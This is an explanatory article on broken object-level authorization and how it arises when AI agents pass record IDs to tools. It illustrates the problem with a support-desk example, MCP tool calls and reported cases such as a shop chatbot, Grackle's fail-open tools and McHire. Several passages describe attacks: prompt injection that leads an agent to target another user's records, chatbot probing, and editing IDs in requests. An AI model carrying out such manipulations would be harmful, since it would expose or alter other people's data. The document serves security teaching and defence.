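# Record IDs in AI agent tool calls and the web precedent of broken object-level authorization

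## What object IDs, authorization checks and agent tool calls are

An object ID is a value, such as a ticket, order or account number, that names one stored record. A web page's address often ends in one, and a phone app that displays an order sends the order's number to a server through a web API, an interface by which one program requests data or actions from another. For more than two decades, some of these servers have returned or changed the record an ID names without checking that the person making the request was allowed to see or change it. This flaw is now called broken object-level authorization, or BOLA.

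AI agents create a new way for broken object-level authorization to occur. An agent here is an application in which a large language model talks with a user and can also ask ordinary software to do things such as look up an order, issue a refund or close a ticket. The model writes each request, including the record's ID. The software that receives the request checks the user's rights to that record only if its developers built in that check.

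### Three questions about one request

At a small support desk, for example, Ana (account 17) owns ticket 48210 and Ben (account 42) owns ticket 48211. An agent answers the desk's chat and has two tools, `get_ticket(ticket_id)` and `close_ticket(ticket_id)`.

The developers need three separate checks for any request that reaches the desk's server. Authentication establishes who is calling. Ana has logged in, and a session token ties her request to account 17. Function-level authorization establishes whether the caller may use the operation at all. If only staff could close tickets, the server would refuse Ana's `close_ticket` calls even on her own tickets. Object-level authorization establishes whether the caller may perform this operation on this particular record, so the answer can vary by ticket and by operation. If Ben shares ticket 48211 with Ana so that she can follow its progress,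 she could be allowed to read it but not to close it.

These checks can fail independently. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), whose lists of security risks many developers use, ranked broken object-level authorization first in its 2019 list for APIs, with separate entries for broken user authentication and broken function-level authorization.

### The flaw in one request

Suppose Ana, properly logged in, looks at the address of her own ticket and changes the last digit. Her browser sends this:

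```
GET /tickets/48211
Cookie: session=(a valid session for account 17)
```

The server confirms the session and confirms that customers may read tickets. Then it runs a database query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = 48211
```

Ben's ticket comes back. Authentication worked, and so did the function-level check. What the developers never wrote is an ownership check, code that compares the record's owner or permissions with the authenticated caller before acting. BOLA is the flaw of acting on a record that the caller names without making that decision. In the simplest case the missing code is one more condition:

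```sql
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = 48211 AND owner_id = 17
```

The 17 has to come from Ana's session, because if it came from the address or a form field, Ana could change that too. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Insecure Direct Object Reference* (2007) contains nearly the same pair of queries for a shopping cart. The unsafe query selects by cart number alone, while the safe one also selects by the session's user.

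Other secure coding practices do not replace an authorization check. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw, gives the example of an invoice page in *CWE-639*. The page lists only the current user's invoices, the code converts the chosen invoice number to an integer, and a parameterized query prevents attackers from inserting database commands. An attacker can still bypass the list and request any invoice, because the developer assumed that users would request only the invoices listed.

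### How the flaw got its names

The older web name for broken object-level authorization is insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. OWASP used it in its 2007 general Top Ten for web applications, where a direct object reference meant any internal reference, such as a filename or database key, that a developer exposes in a URL or form. OWASP's real-world example was an Australian Taxation Office site where, in 2000, a legitimate user changed the company tax number in the URL and collected the details of around 17,000 companies.

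The name IDOR emphasizes the reference, as did the early advice. In 2007, OWASP said the best protection was to avoid exposing such references, and that developers who had to expose them should check authorization. By 2019, OWASP was telling API developers to consider object-level authorization checks in every function that uses a caller's input to reach a data source. The identity company Auth0 states the later view directly in *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk*, which argues that the real problem is the authorization mechanism, not the object ID. That seems right for the support desk, where ticket 48211 needs some identifier and Ben has to be able to use it.

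Between those two dates, OWASP briefly stopped listing the flaw separately. In 2017 it merged the 2013 entries for IDOR and missing function-level access control into a single category, broken access control, according to its *Top 10-2017 Release Notes* (2017). OWASP's 2004 list had a category of the same name, and MITRE also files the weakness under that one. Broken access control rose to first place in the general Top Ten in 2021 and stayed there in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025). ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* explains that OWASP decided in 2019 that the growing use of APIs called for a list of their own. That list separated record-level from function-level failures again and put BOLA first, where it stayed in the 2023 edition.

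The CWE catalogue lists much the same flaw as CWE-639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The entry covers systems that fail to stop one user from reaching another's data by changing the key that identifies it. An engineer at the security firm Cigital submitted it in January 2008. MITRE adds that the attacker would probably have to be an authenticated user, as Ana is.

Practitioners often treat the names as synonyms, as the summary *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* does. But MITRE notes that IDOR, as OWASP uses the term, also covers path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a filename to reach files outside the intended directory, and that BOLA may extend to objects that aren't referenced directly. MITRE says the relationship between the two terms still needs investigation. These distinctions don't affect Ana's request, which fits all three labels.

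The flaw is also common. GCVE's *CWE-639*, a page in a public vulnerability database, counts 5,428 published vulnerabilities classified under that number. One from October 2026 affects Grafana Enterprise, a product for building monitoring dashboards. A service account with user-management rights in one organization could read, modify, disable or delete users in other organizations on the same installation.

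### How a tool call works

A tool call is a language model's request, written in an agreed format, to run a named function with particular arguments. The model cannot run code on the desk's server itself. Many agents discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the sequence.

It begins with a description. The server sends the agent's client software a list of tools, each with a name, an explanation in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the arguments that the tool expects. For the support desk, one entry might look like this:

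```json
{
  "name": "get_ticket",
  "description": "Return one support ticket",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "ticket_id": { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

The client gives the model this description along with Ana's message. Ana has asked what is happening with ticket 48211. The model selects `get_ticket`, takes the number from her message and writes the call, which the client sends to the server:

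```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": 48211 }
  }
}
```

The number is now a model-supplied ID, an object ID that the model writes as an argument and sends to the backend. Here it came from Ana. It could also have come from a mistake by the model, or from prompt injection, where the model reads a sentence in an old ticket as data but follows it as an instruction. The request would look the same in every case. MITRE's phrase "user-controlled key" is slightly inexact for agents, because Ana influences the number but the model writes it.

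Those arguments don't identify Ana either. MCP requests carry some metadata about the client, but in the example published with the July 2026 version of the protocol, the client information is the name and version of an application, "my-app" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Ana's identity has to reach the server some other way, such as through a credential on the request.

Next comes argument validation. If the model had written "my latest ticket" where the number belongs, the schema check would fail and the server would return an error, which the model could use to correct the call. But 48211 is an integer, so it passes. A stricter schema would not change that. The developers could demand exactly five digits, or set a minimum and a maximum, and Ben's ticket number would satisfy every rule that Ana's does. The trouble is in what the check takes as input:

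```
valid(ticket_id)                      same result for Ana and for Ben
allowed(caller, operation, record)    no for Ana, yes for Ben
```

A fixed schema computes the first function, whose result does not depend on the caller, so it cannot be right for both of them. A server could generate a fresh schema for Ana that permitted only the value 48210, but it would first have to look up which tickets are Ana's, and that lookup is itself authorization work. Model Context Protocol lists these duties as separate security requirements. Servers must validate all tool inputs, and they must implement proper access controls.

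The protocol also allows a server to offer different tools to different callers according to their permissions, which is function-level authorization. A server could use this to hide `close_ticket` from customers, but a customer who has `get_ticket` can still call it with any ticket number.

After validation, the server runs the tool handler, which is ordinary server code like the code behind a web page. The handler often reaches the database with a service credential that belongs to the agent application and can usually access every customer's records. If the handler only looks up the ticket by number, it fetches Ben's ticket. The server returns the text to the client, the client passes it to the model, and the model summarizes Ben's problem for Ana. With `close_ticket`, the harm happens earlier, because the handler closes Ben's ticket before the model receives any result.

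The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the arguments before sending them. This can help the user catch a record ID that the model got wrong. If Ana wants someone else's record, though, confirmation won't stop her, because she would be approving her own request.

Models also handle more IDs under the July 2026 version. MCP no longer keeps a session that links one call to the next, so the specification advises developers who need continuity to have a tool return an explicit handle, a server-issued reference, which the model passes back as an argument. In the specification's example, the model includes a shopping basket's `basket_id` in each call. The non-binding design guidance states that on servers with authenticated users, a handle "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorization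 against it every time.

### Naming a thing and having authority over it

That distinction between a name and a capability is older than the web. The software architect Norm Hardy drew it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) from what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system,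 which permitted the write because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because a less privileged party led it to. The user had no right to write to (SYSX)BILL but gave its name to the compiler, which wrote to the file using its own authority. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the license from the staff, and no way to specify which one it was relying on for a given write.

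The support desk's handler is in the same position. Ana supplies the number 48211 through the model, and the service credential supplies the permission to read that record. The database returns the row because the credential is allowed to read everything. Supplying the number is called "designation", and GNU's *confused deputy* describes the problem as a possible consequence of separating designation from authorization.

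Hardy considered having the compiler inspect filenames but found no workable rule. Refusing every name in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to that directory, and refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Any filter on ticket numbers has the same problem, because a ticket number doesn't show whether the requester may see the ticket. Hardy also pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the staff added the license. A `get_ticket` handler can become wrong the same way. A bare lookup is harmless while it runs under database permissions limited to Ana's records. Once someone switches it to the service credential, the same line returns Ben's ticket, and a reviewer who reads only the handler will see no change.

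Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use, so that a request for (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would fail. An ownership check has a similar effect at the support desk, where the service credential reads the record but Ana's rights determine whether it may do so. Hardy thought the fix was clumsy, partly because some applications soon needed more than two authorities. He preferred references that themselves carry permission.

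One difference is that Hardy's compiler passed along exactly the filename the user typed, while a language model composes its arguments. Ana can ask about her own ticket and the call can still contain 48211.

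## Why web APIs that trusted client-chosen IDs failed

Many of the web APIs that gave out other people's records had working logins, and their developers would have agreed that Ana should not read Ben's tickets. They left out the ownership check for ordinary reasons, often several at the same site.

### A valid login taken as permission

Web frameworks make it easy to require a login. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, give an example in which one line, `@login_required`, turns away anyone who has no session. The function below it then fetches an invoice by the number in the address, so any logged-in customer can read any invoice. The same code at the support desk would look like this:

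```python
@app.get("/tickets/<int:ticket_id>")
@login_required
def get_ticket(ticket_id):
    return Ticket.query.get(ticket_id)
```

A framework can supply `@login_required` ready-made because it runs before the function has loaded the ticket and works the same way on every page of every site. An ownership check depends on who owns ticket 48211 and what ownership means at this support desk, so the desk's developers have to write it. Code without that check still looks protected, because every function has `@login_required` above it.

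The server also does not keep track of which ticket Ana was just viewing. ISACA traces the flaw to servers that do not fully track the client's state and rely on the object IDs the client sends. Each request includes a session and a ticket ID, but the server does not check that the session's user may access that ticket unless a developer writes code to do so.

### Links that hid other people's records

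MITRE's invoice page is an example of a very common arrangement, in which a list page and a detail page run different queries:

```sql
-- Ana's list of tickets
SELECT id, title FROM tickets WHERE owner_id = 17

-- the page for one ticket
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = 48210
```

A developer who leaves the owner condition out of the first query will soon notice, because Ana's list will fill up with other customers' tickets. Leaving it out of the second query causes no visible problem as long as Ana opens tickets by clicking links on her list. Anyone who tests the site this way will see only their own tickets and wrongly conclude that customers can't reach each other's.

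But Ana controls her own browser and can send requests that the page never offers her. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from US and Australian cyber agencies, lists the usual methods. A user can change an identifier in the URL, in submitted form data or in a cookie, or use a web proxy, a program that intercepts the browser's requests, to edit the values in them.

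Hiding buttons creates the same false assurance. The desk's website may show a "Close" button only on Ana's own tickets, but the server will still accept a request to close 48211 if nobody wrote a permission check on the server. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) examined public reports on HackerOne, a platform where organizations invite outside researchers to report flaws. In 41.7% of the reports that Kaur confirmed as BOLA, the attacker could delete, change or trigger something on another user's record, not just read it.

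### One check for every handler

Most applications have no single place that checks ownership for every record request, so each handler has to do the check itself or call code that does. The applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes, and the largest had 999. A route is an address and the code that handles requests to it.

At that scale even careful developers leave gaps. Suppose that all 220 routes need an ownership check and that developers get each one right 99% of the time, independently. The chance that they get every one right is

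0.99<sup>220</sup> ≈ 0.11

and on average about two routes will have no working check. These numbers are only illustrative, since plenty of routes don't take a record ID at all. Omissions also cluster. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, looked at functions in the same files as known flaws. Of the 37 that their detection tool flagged most confidently, 24 had the same flaw as their neighbour.

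One missing ownership check exposes every record of that type. Ndebugre (2026), in *BACGUARD*, attributes this to authorization being spread through the application's logic. At the support desk, the developers might check ownership when a customer reads or closes a ticket. Two years later, someone adds a route that exports a ticket as a PDF and forgets the check. Ana can now export any ticket in the database, despite the checks on the other two routes.

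A missing ownership check also causes no visible error, because the handler still returns the ticket, as its developer expected. CISA recommends that applications deny access by default. With that default, if a developer forgets to write a permission rule, the page doesn't work for anyone, and someone will report the problem on the first day.

### Checks that tested the wrong thing

Some of the failing handlers did contain an authorization check. Yang and colleagues define a sound check as one that uses the authenticated caller's identity, covers the record the code will actually access, ends the request when it fails, and is strong enough for the operation. Developers get each of these conditions wrong in practice. They check the caller's own record instead of the requested one, or take the caller's identity from a field that the client filled in. Sometimes the code detects a violation but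 continues with the request. It may also require only read permission to change a record, or check only some of the IDs in a batch.

*Suspected Until Inspected* describes a flawed permission check in an open-source business-intelligence platform. Users can revoke personal access tokens, which let their scripts call the platform's API. Before deleting a token, the code used a permissions library to check whether the caller was allowed to do so. The check specified the correct action and object type, but the developers built the token description they passed to the library from the caller's own user ID and organization, plus the token ID in the request, instead of using the stored token. The token therefore always appeared to belong to the caller. The code then deleted it by token ID alone, so a user could delete someone else's token by sending its ID.

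Translated to the support desk, the mistake looks like this:

```python
ticket = {"id": ticket_id, "owner_id": session.account_id}
if not can_close(session.account_id, ticket):
    raise Forbidden()
db.execute("UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = ?", [ticket_id])
```

Ana passes this check for every ticket. The fix is to load ticket 48211 from the database first and compare Ana's account with the owner stored there. On the real platform, a user with the lowest default role could delete someone else's token after learning its ID, even if the token belonged to another customer organization. Any automation that depended on the token would then break.

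A check can also cover too little. GCVE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* lists an October 2026 flaw in InvoiceShelf, an open-source invoicing application. Its permission policy for notes didn't check which company a note belonged to, so users could read, change and delete other companies' notes. Permissions can also go out of date. In one of Kaur's cases, from the shopping platform Shopify, staff could still open a customer's personal information after the customer had been removed from the company, which should have ended the staff's access.

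### IDs that phone apps and single-page sites exposed

A server that builds complete web pages can keep some IDs private. It can store Ana's cart ID in her session and show her the cart at `/cart`, so the request contains no cart ID for her to change. Phone apps and single-page sites, which load once and then fetch data in the background, build the screen on the user's device. To show Ana her tickets, the app requests a list of IDs from the server, then sends those IDs back to fetch each ticket, comment and attachment. IDs that used to stay on the server now pass through Ana's device, where she can read and edit them.

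The flaw had already caused the Australian Taxation Office leak on an ordinary website in 2000, but web APIs multiplied the places where it could occur. ISACA cites a Cloudflare figure that API calls make up 54% of the requests Cloudflare handles. OWASP's 2023 description of broken object-level authorization (BOLA), which ThreatX (2023) reproduces, calls the problem "extremely common" in applications built on APIs.

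API responses can also contain other people's IDs, and an ID that nobody could guess gives little protection once the server has sent it out. If the desk's app displays the comments on a shared ticket, the server may send the account number of everyone who commented, whether or not the app shows it. Kaur describes attacks in which the attacker gets an ID from one endpoint (one address in the API) and submits it to another that doesn't check ownership.

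### Tests that used one account

A developer testing `get_ticket` would normally create a test account, give it a ticket, request the ticket and confirm that it comes back. That test passes whether or not the ownership check exists:

| Test | Without an ownership check | With an ownership check |
|---|---|---|
| Ana requests 48210 | Ticket returned | Ticket returned |
| Ana requests 48211 | Ticket returned | Request refused |

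Only the second row distinguishes a safe server from an unsafe one. That test needs a second account with its own ticket, and someone has to think to write a test that passes when the server refuses the request. Feature tests usually confirm that people can do what the product promises, so a team could have hundreds of passing tests and no evidence of whether Ben's ticket is protected.

Two ordinary customer accounts are better for finding broken object-level authorization than a customer and an administrator, because the administrator may be entitled to see every ticket. CISA advises testers to use accounts with different privilege levels, such as a normal user and an administrator, which helps find customers who can reach administrators' data. In Kaur's sample, though, only 11.9% of confirmed cases let a user reach something reserved for administrators.

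### Why firewalls and scanners missed it

A web application firewall sits in front of a site and inspects incoming requests for signs of attack, such as a database command typed into a search box. Ana's request for ticket 48211 has none. It has the same method, address and format as Ben's request for the same ticket, and each carries a valid session. As Ndebugre points out, a malicious request differs from a legitimate one in who owns the object, and ownership is recorded in the database, which the firewall doesn't check.

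Ndebugre also tested an open-source firewall with a standard set of rules on a deliberately vulnerable application. The firewall stopped 40% of the access-control attacks and blocked 25% of the legitimate requests. The test used only five attack scenarios, repeated 30 times, and at least one was a different kind of attack, so the percentages are weak evidence about firewalls in general. The mechanism is a better reason to expect firewalls to fail.

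A firewall or log monitor might still detect the volume if Ana requested thousands of tickets in a row. CISA recommends alerts for this and notes that the web error codes 403 (forbidden) and 404 (not found) often accompany attempts to try one ID after another. But those codes appear only when a request fails. If a server has no ownership check and numbers its tickets consecutively, nearly every guess succeeds, and an alert that counts errors may never go off.

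Tools that scan source code have a different limitation. They are good at finding injection flaws, in which text from a request reaches a database or browser in a form that can act as a command, because the rule for recognizing that path through the code is the same in every application. Duarte and colleagues contrast this with their invoice function, which would be correct as written in an application where all users share their invoices. A scanner with fixed rules can detect that the function looks up an invoice by ID, but not whether this company considers invoices private or whether code somewhere else has already limited the caller to their own. It would have to report every lookup by ID or miss the dangerous ones. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used scanners, found none of the 30 known access-control flaws that Duarte and colleagues tested them on, whereas a newer tool that uses a language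 model to read each route found 19.

CISA cautions that not all scanners that send requests to a running site can find BOLA, and that those that can may need a specially configured environment and custom rules. Results from automated bug hunting fit this. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that 78% of the valid findings from "hackbots" in HackerOne's 2025 report were cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser and that follows well-known patterns.

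OWASP nevertheless rates BOLA as easy to detect, and for a human attacker it is. Ana knows which tickets she opened, so if the server sends her one with Ben's name and complaint in it, she can tell that the API is vulnerable.

### Requests that worked

Three of the reports in Kaur's collection show how small the attacker's change to a request can be.

| System | Request that worked | What it reached | Missing check |
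|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | `POST /bugs.json` with another organization's `organization_id` | Private bug reports of any organization | Whether the caller belonged to that organization |
| Mozilla | `POST /v1/account/destroy` with another person's email address | Deletion of that person's account | Whether the email address matched the session |
| Nextcloud | `GET` request for an out-of-office notice, with another person's username in the address | Private absence details, including travel destination and phone number | Whether the caller could see that person's details |

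Researchers reported these flaws to the organizations, whose security teams confirmed them, so the table shows what attackers could have done, not actual thefts. HackerOne, whose business is finding such flaws, had one in its own platform. The IDs used to name records included an organization number, an email address and a username, and people freely share the last two.

In November 2025, people exploited broken access control in the API of OpenReview, the platform on which many machine-learning conferences run peer review. The flaw exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee decisions) for more than 10,000 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference. Duarte and colleagues report that people who obtained the data harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. The organizers restored the scores from before the breach and gave every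 submission a new area chair, but they could not make the reviewers anonymous again.

### The 2023 government advisory

By then, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US National Security Agency had already warned about this kind of flaw in their joint advisory on IDOR, published on July 27, 2023. They gave three reasons for the number of breaches: the flaws are common, they are hard to prevent outside the development process, and attackers can exploit them at scale with automated tools. The agencies wrote that the flaws are hard to prevent because each use case is unique and no "simple library or security function" can solve the problem.

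The advisory cites three incidents:

- In 2019, a US financial company exposed more than 800 million personal files, among them bank statements and mortgage payment documents.
- In 2021, "stalkerware" apps, which secretly monitor someone's phone, exposed messages, call records, photos and locations from hundreds of thousands of devices. The apps all sent their data to the same server infrastructure, which contained the flaw.
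- In an incident that the agencies date to 2012, an attacker collected the personal data of more than 100,000 mobile device owners from a US communications company's public website.

Some of these incidents differ from Ana's request because the systems involved didn't require a login. The agencies count these as IDOR too, since they define it as a failure to check "the authentication or authorization" of the user. The news report that the advisory cites for the 2019 case concerns First American, a title insurance company, where anyone with a link to one document could change the number in the link and open somebody else's document without logging in. The 2022 breach at the Australian phone company Optus also came through an API that released customer records without a login. In both cases, requiring a login would have kept out the general public but would not have stopped one customer from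 opening another's files.

The agencies mainly recommend that developers check authentication and authorization on every request that reads, changes or deletes sensitive data. They also suggest replacing visible IDs with long random ones, but only in addition to these checks, because knowing an ID should not be enough to grant access. They advise organizations that only buy software to choose vendors carefully, install patches promptly and test what is exposed to the internet. These measures are weaker because a company that runs someone else's ticketing product cannot add the missing authorization check to `get_ticket` itself.

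### How common the flaw still is

No published figure gives the share of web APIs with broken object-level authorization (BOLA). The available figures measure different things, and several also include other flaws.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) reports that on average 3.73% of tested applications had at least one weakness in the broken access control category. The data cover more than 2.8 million applications, and each application counts once, however many instances it has. This suggests that broken access control is widespread, but 3.73% is not a reliable estimate of the rate of BOLA. It is too high because the category includes 40 types of weakness, but it may also be too low because OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and missing ownership checks are among the hardest flaws to find with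 automated tests.

The Top 25 list of dangerous software weaknesses draws on published vulnerability records, which mostly concern products that many organizations install. MITRE (2025) placed CWE-639, the catalogue entry closest to BOLA, 24th. It was a new entry that year, and the related weakness "missing authorization" rose five places to fourth (SecurityWeek, 2025). Part of the change may come from the method. MITRE (2025) used raw data for the new list, which let in more specific weakness types and pushed out some broad ones. CWE-639 is a specific type, so it could have entered the list without becoming more common.

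Valid IDOR reports have risen 29% since 2024, and IDOR reports have grown 116% over five years, according to HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*. The underlying report, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025* (2025), draws on 1,950 company programs. The number of reports grows when more researchers look or more companies join, even if the software stays the same. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reports of cross-site scripting on the same platform barely grew over the five years. Researchers may also have shifted their attention to IDOR as simpler flaws became harder to find.

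Kaur's work is a reason to be careful with any count based on labels. Kaur took the 200 most upvoted HackerOne disclosures from January 2021 to January 2026 that were tagged "IDOR" or "Improper Access Control". After removing reports that described a different kind of flaw or gave too little detail, Kaur could fully classify 107, of which 84 were BOLA. That is 78.5% of the classified reports but only 42% of the original 200. These percentages can't be applied directly to HackerOne's IDOR figures, because 138 of the 200 reports had the broader "Improper Access Control" tag. The classification is also somewhat uncertain, because a language model made the first pass, and when Kaur independently sorted 20 reports into types of BOLA, the two agreed on 17.

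The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran their detection tool on the code of popular open-source applications, including Gitea (code hosting), Grafana (dashboards) and Strapi (content management). They found 112 exploitable access-control flaws that nobody had reported before, even though the code was public.

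## Recorded cases of the same mistake in AI agent systems

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 describe missing authorization checks in shop chatbots, an agent platform, a hiring site and a gym's booking system. It is tempting to count them all as failures of AI agents. In several of them, though, the flaw was in an ordinary web API that happened to belong to an AI product, and no language model handled the record ID. The support desk shows how the cases differ:

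| What goes wrong | At the support desk | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes an ID to a tool that checks nothing | Ana asks the agent about ticket 48211, and `get_ticket` returns it | An online shop's order chatbot, probably Yuma AI Chat |
| A tool layer checks some tools and not others | `get_ticket` refuses 48211, but `close_ticket` closes it | Grackle |
| An AI product has an ordinary flaw in its own web interface | Ana edits a request from her browser, and the agent plays no part | McDonald's hiring platform, MetaMCP, CreditNirvana |
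| An agent is the client of someone else's flawed API | Ana's personal assistant logs in to the desk's API as Ana and closes Ben's ticket | An Australian gym's booking system |

Only the shop chatbots and Grackle repeat the web mistake through model-supplied IDs. Their developers gave a model a tool that acted on whatever ID the model wrote. In the gym case, a model also chose the target, but the gym's software company had built a web API, not a tool for the model. A person could have sent the same request by hand.

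### Chatbots that gave out other customers' orders

The clearest case is a shop chatbot that disclosed customers' contact and delivery details to anyone who typed in an order number. Sumit Shah described it in a Medium post in November 2025, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, set out how it worked. The model picked the order number out of the user's message and wrote a tool call, and the backend put the number into a database query:

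```
getOrderInfo(order_id="ABC137420")

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id='ABC137420'
```

The backend didn't check whether the person asking had placed the order, or even whether they had logged in. Its query is the same one that returned Ben's ticket to Ana, apart from the table name.

An outsider could ask the chatbot for the "digital address" on an order and receive the customer's email address. The outsider could get the street and city by asking further questions, and could request the shipping details of several orders in one message. The order numbers were easy to guess because each combined the same three letters with a six-digit number, which allows a million possibilities. The chatbot didn't limit how fast anyone could ask, so a script making one lookup per second could try them all in under twelve days.

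Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the request for the "digital address" a prompt injection. The odd wording may have been meant to get around a rule about email addresses, but the message contains no hidden instruction and doesn't tell the model to ignore anything. A customer could send the same sentence about their own order, so screening messages for attacks would have been a poor fix. The researchers also identify the backend's missing authorization as the core flaw and think the model makes it easier to exploit.

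The model made the attack easier. On an ordinary website, an attacker has to find and edit the request that contains the order number, but here a plain sentence was enough. The attacker could also choose which parts of the record to see. A delivery-status page shows only the fields its designers picked, whereas `SELECT *` fetches every column. If the backend passed the whole row to the model, as the query suggests, the model could answer questions about any column.

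The only evidence for this case is one person's report. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian list it as a documented example, but their own experiments tested a different flaw, in which an attacker makes a server fetch internal web addresses.

A second report makes it less likely that the shop was an isolated case. The security company Tenable (2026) found that Yuma AI Chat, a chatbot service used by multiple online shops, disclosed other customers' purchases and shipping addresses. An attacker could get this information without logging in, by supplying either an order number or a customer's email address. A model probably passed the ID to a tool that didn't check authorization, but Tenable doesn't explain how the chatbot retrieves order data, so this isn't certain.

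Shops have reason to answer people who haven't logged in, because many customers buy as guests and have no account. The server then has no session to compare with the order's owner, so the shop needs other evidence, such as the order number and email address together. Yuma's chatbot accepted either one alone, and many people know a customer's email address. Yuma runs the service for many shops, so one missing check exposes the customers of all of them. Tenable lists no known solution, although a shop can remove the chatbot.

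A chatbot can leak records even when nobody supplies a record ID. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a test of a client's public chatbot, which offered to fetch the first 100 entries in a table. The tester accepted and received 100 rows of sensitive customer data, although every attempt to talk the chatbot out of its restrictions had failed. Like the order chatbot, this one could read far more than its user was entitled to see. An ownership check on a `customer_id` argument would not have helped, because the request didn't name a customer. The query had to be limited to rows the user was entitled to see.

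### How Grackle's tool layer became the only barrier

Grackle is a system whose AI agents work on tasks using tools from an MCP server. Some agents are "scoped", meaning they should be able to affect only their own part of the work. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (July 2, 2026) describes how scoped agents could change tasks and sessions outside that scope. Each tool contained its own authorization code, and several tools that changed data did not check the target's workspace or "ancestry", although similar tools did. Ancestry presumably refers to whether a task descended from one the agent was allowed to control.

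The same arrangement at the support desk would look like this:

```python
def get_ticket(caller, ticket_id):
    require_owner(caller, ticket_id)
    return backend.get(ticket_id, key=SERVER_KEY)

def close_ticket(caller, ticket_id):
    return backend.close(ticket_id, key=SERVER_KEY)
```

A reviewer who opened `get_ticket` would correctly conclude that it protects Ben's ticket. The second function lacks that protection, so Ana can close ticket 48211 even though she can't read it.

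A gap like this does less damage when another layer behind it makes the same check. Grackle had no such layer. Its MCP server sent every request to the backend with the full server API key, and the backend didn't authorize requests according to who had originally made them. Suppose a scoped agent asked to alter another agent's task through one of the faulty tools:

1. The MCP server knew which agent was calling but didn't compare that agent with the task.
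2. The server forwarded the task's ID to the backend with its own unrestricted key.
3. The backend accepted the key and made the change.

By the last step, the request had the server's authority, although the agent had chosen the target. The MCP server was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler when it wrote to the billing file. An ownership check in the backend alone might not have been enough. If the forwarded request contained only the server's key and the task's ID, the backend couldn't tell which agent had made it. The MCP server would also have had to send the caller's identity, taken from the agent's login and not from anything the model wrote.

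The advisory's title calls the authorization "fail-open" because tools still ran when their developers forgot the check. Under the deny-by-default rule that CISA recommends, those tools would not have run.

The attacker could be a malicious agent or someone who plants text for a well-behaved agent to read. For example, a prompt injection in a document could lead a scoped agent to write another session's ID into a tool call, even though its owner never asked for that. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs only a low level of access and no action from another user. The flaw affected every version up to 0.132.1, and GitLab still listed no fix on July 12.

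The advisory combines four audit findings, plus a duplicate, into a single "systemic" pattern. The problem was therefore more than one forgotten line of code, and it arose in the same way as on the web. The advisory is stronger evidence than the report on the order chatbot because it identifies the package, the versions and the mechanism. It establishes what a scoped agent could do but doesn't report that anyone did it.

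### Ordinary web flaws in AI products

In 2025, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into McHire, the hiring site for most McDonald's franchises, through a staff login page rather than its chatbot. Applicants on the site chat with Olivia, a bot from the company Paradox.ai. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how the two first tried prompt injection on Olivia without success. The bot seemed to have only a fixed list of replies. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai staff, entered 123456 as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

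They then used the same method as Ana. The site fetched an applicant's details through an API request with a `lead_id`, which was about 64,185,742 for their own test application. They lowered the number and received another applicant's name, email address, phone number and address. The response also included a token for logging in to the applicants' site as that person.

The weak password let two outsiders into an account for one test restaurant with no real applicants, but the missing ownership check gave that account access to every other restaurant's applicants. Krebs on Security (2025) attributes the exposure of 64 million records to the password. Carroll and Curry point out that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have reached the same records, so a real restaurant's manager wouldn't have needed to guess a password.

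The 64 million figure closely matches the `lead_id` that the two researchers started from, so it probably reflects how many application records the numbering covered. The researchers viewed only seven records while testing, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025).

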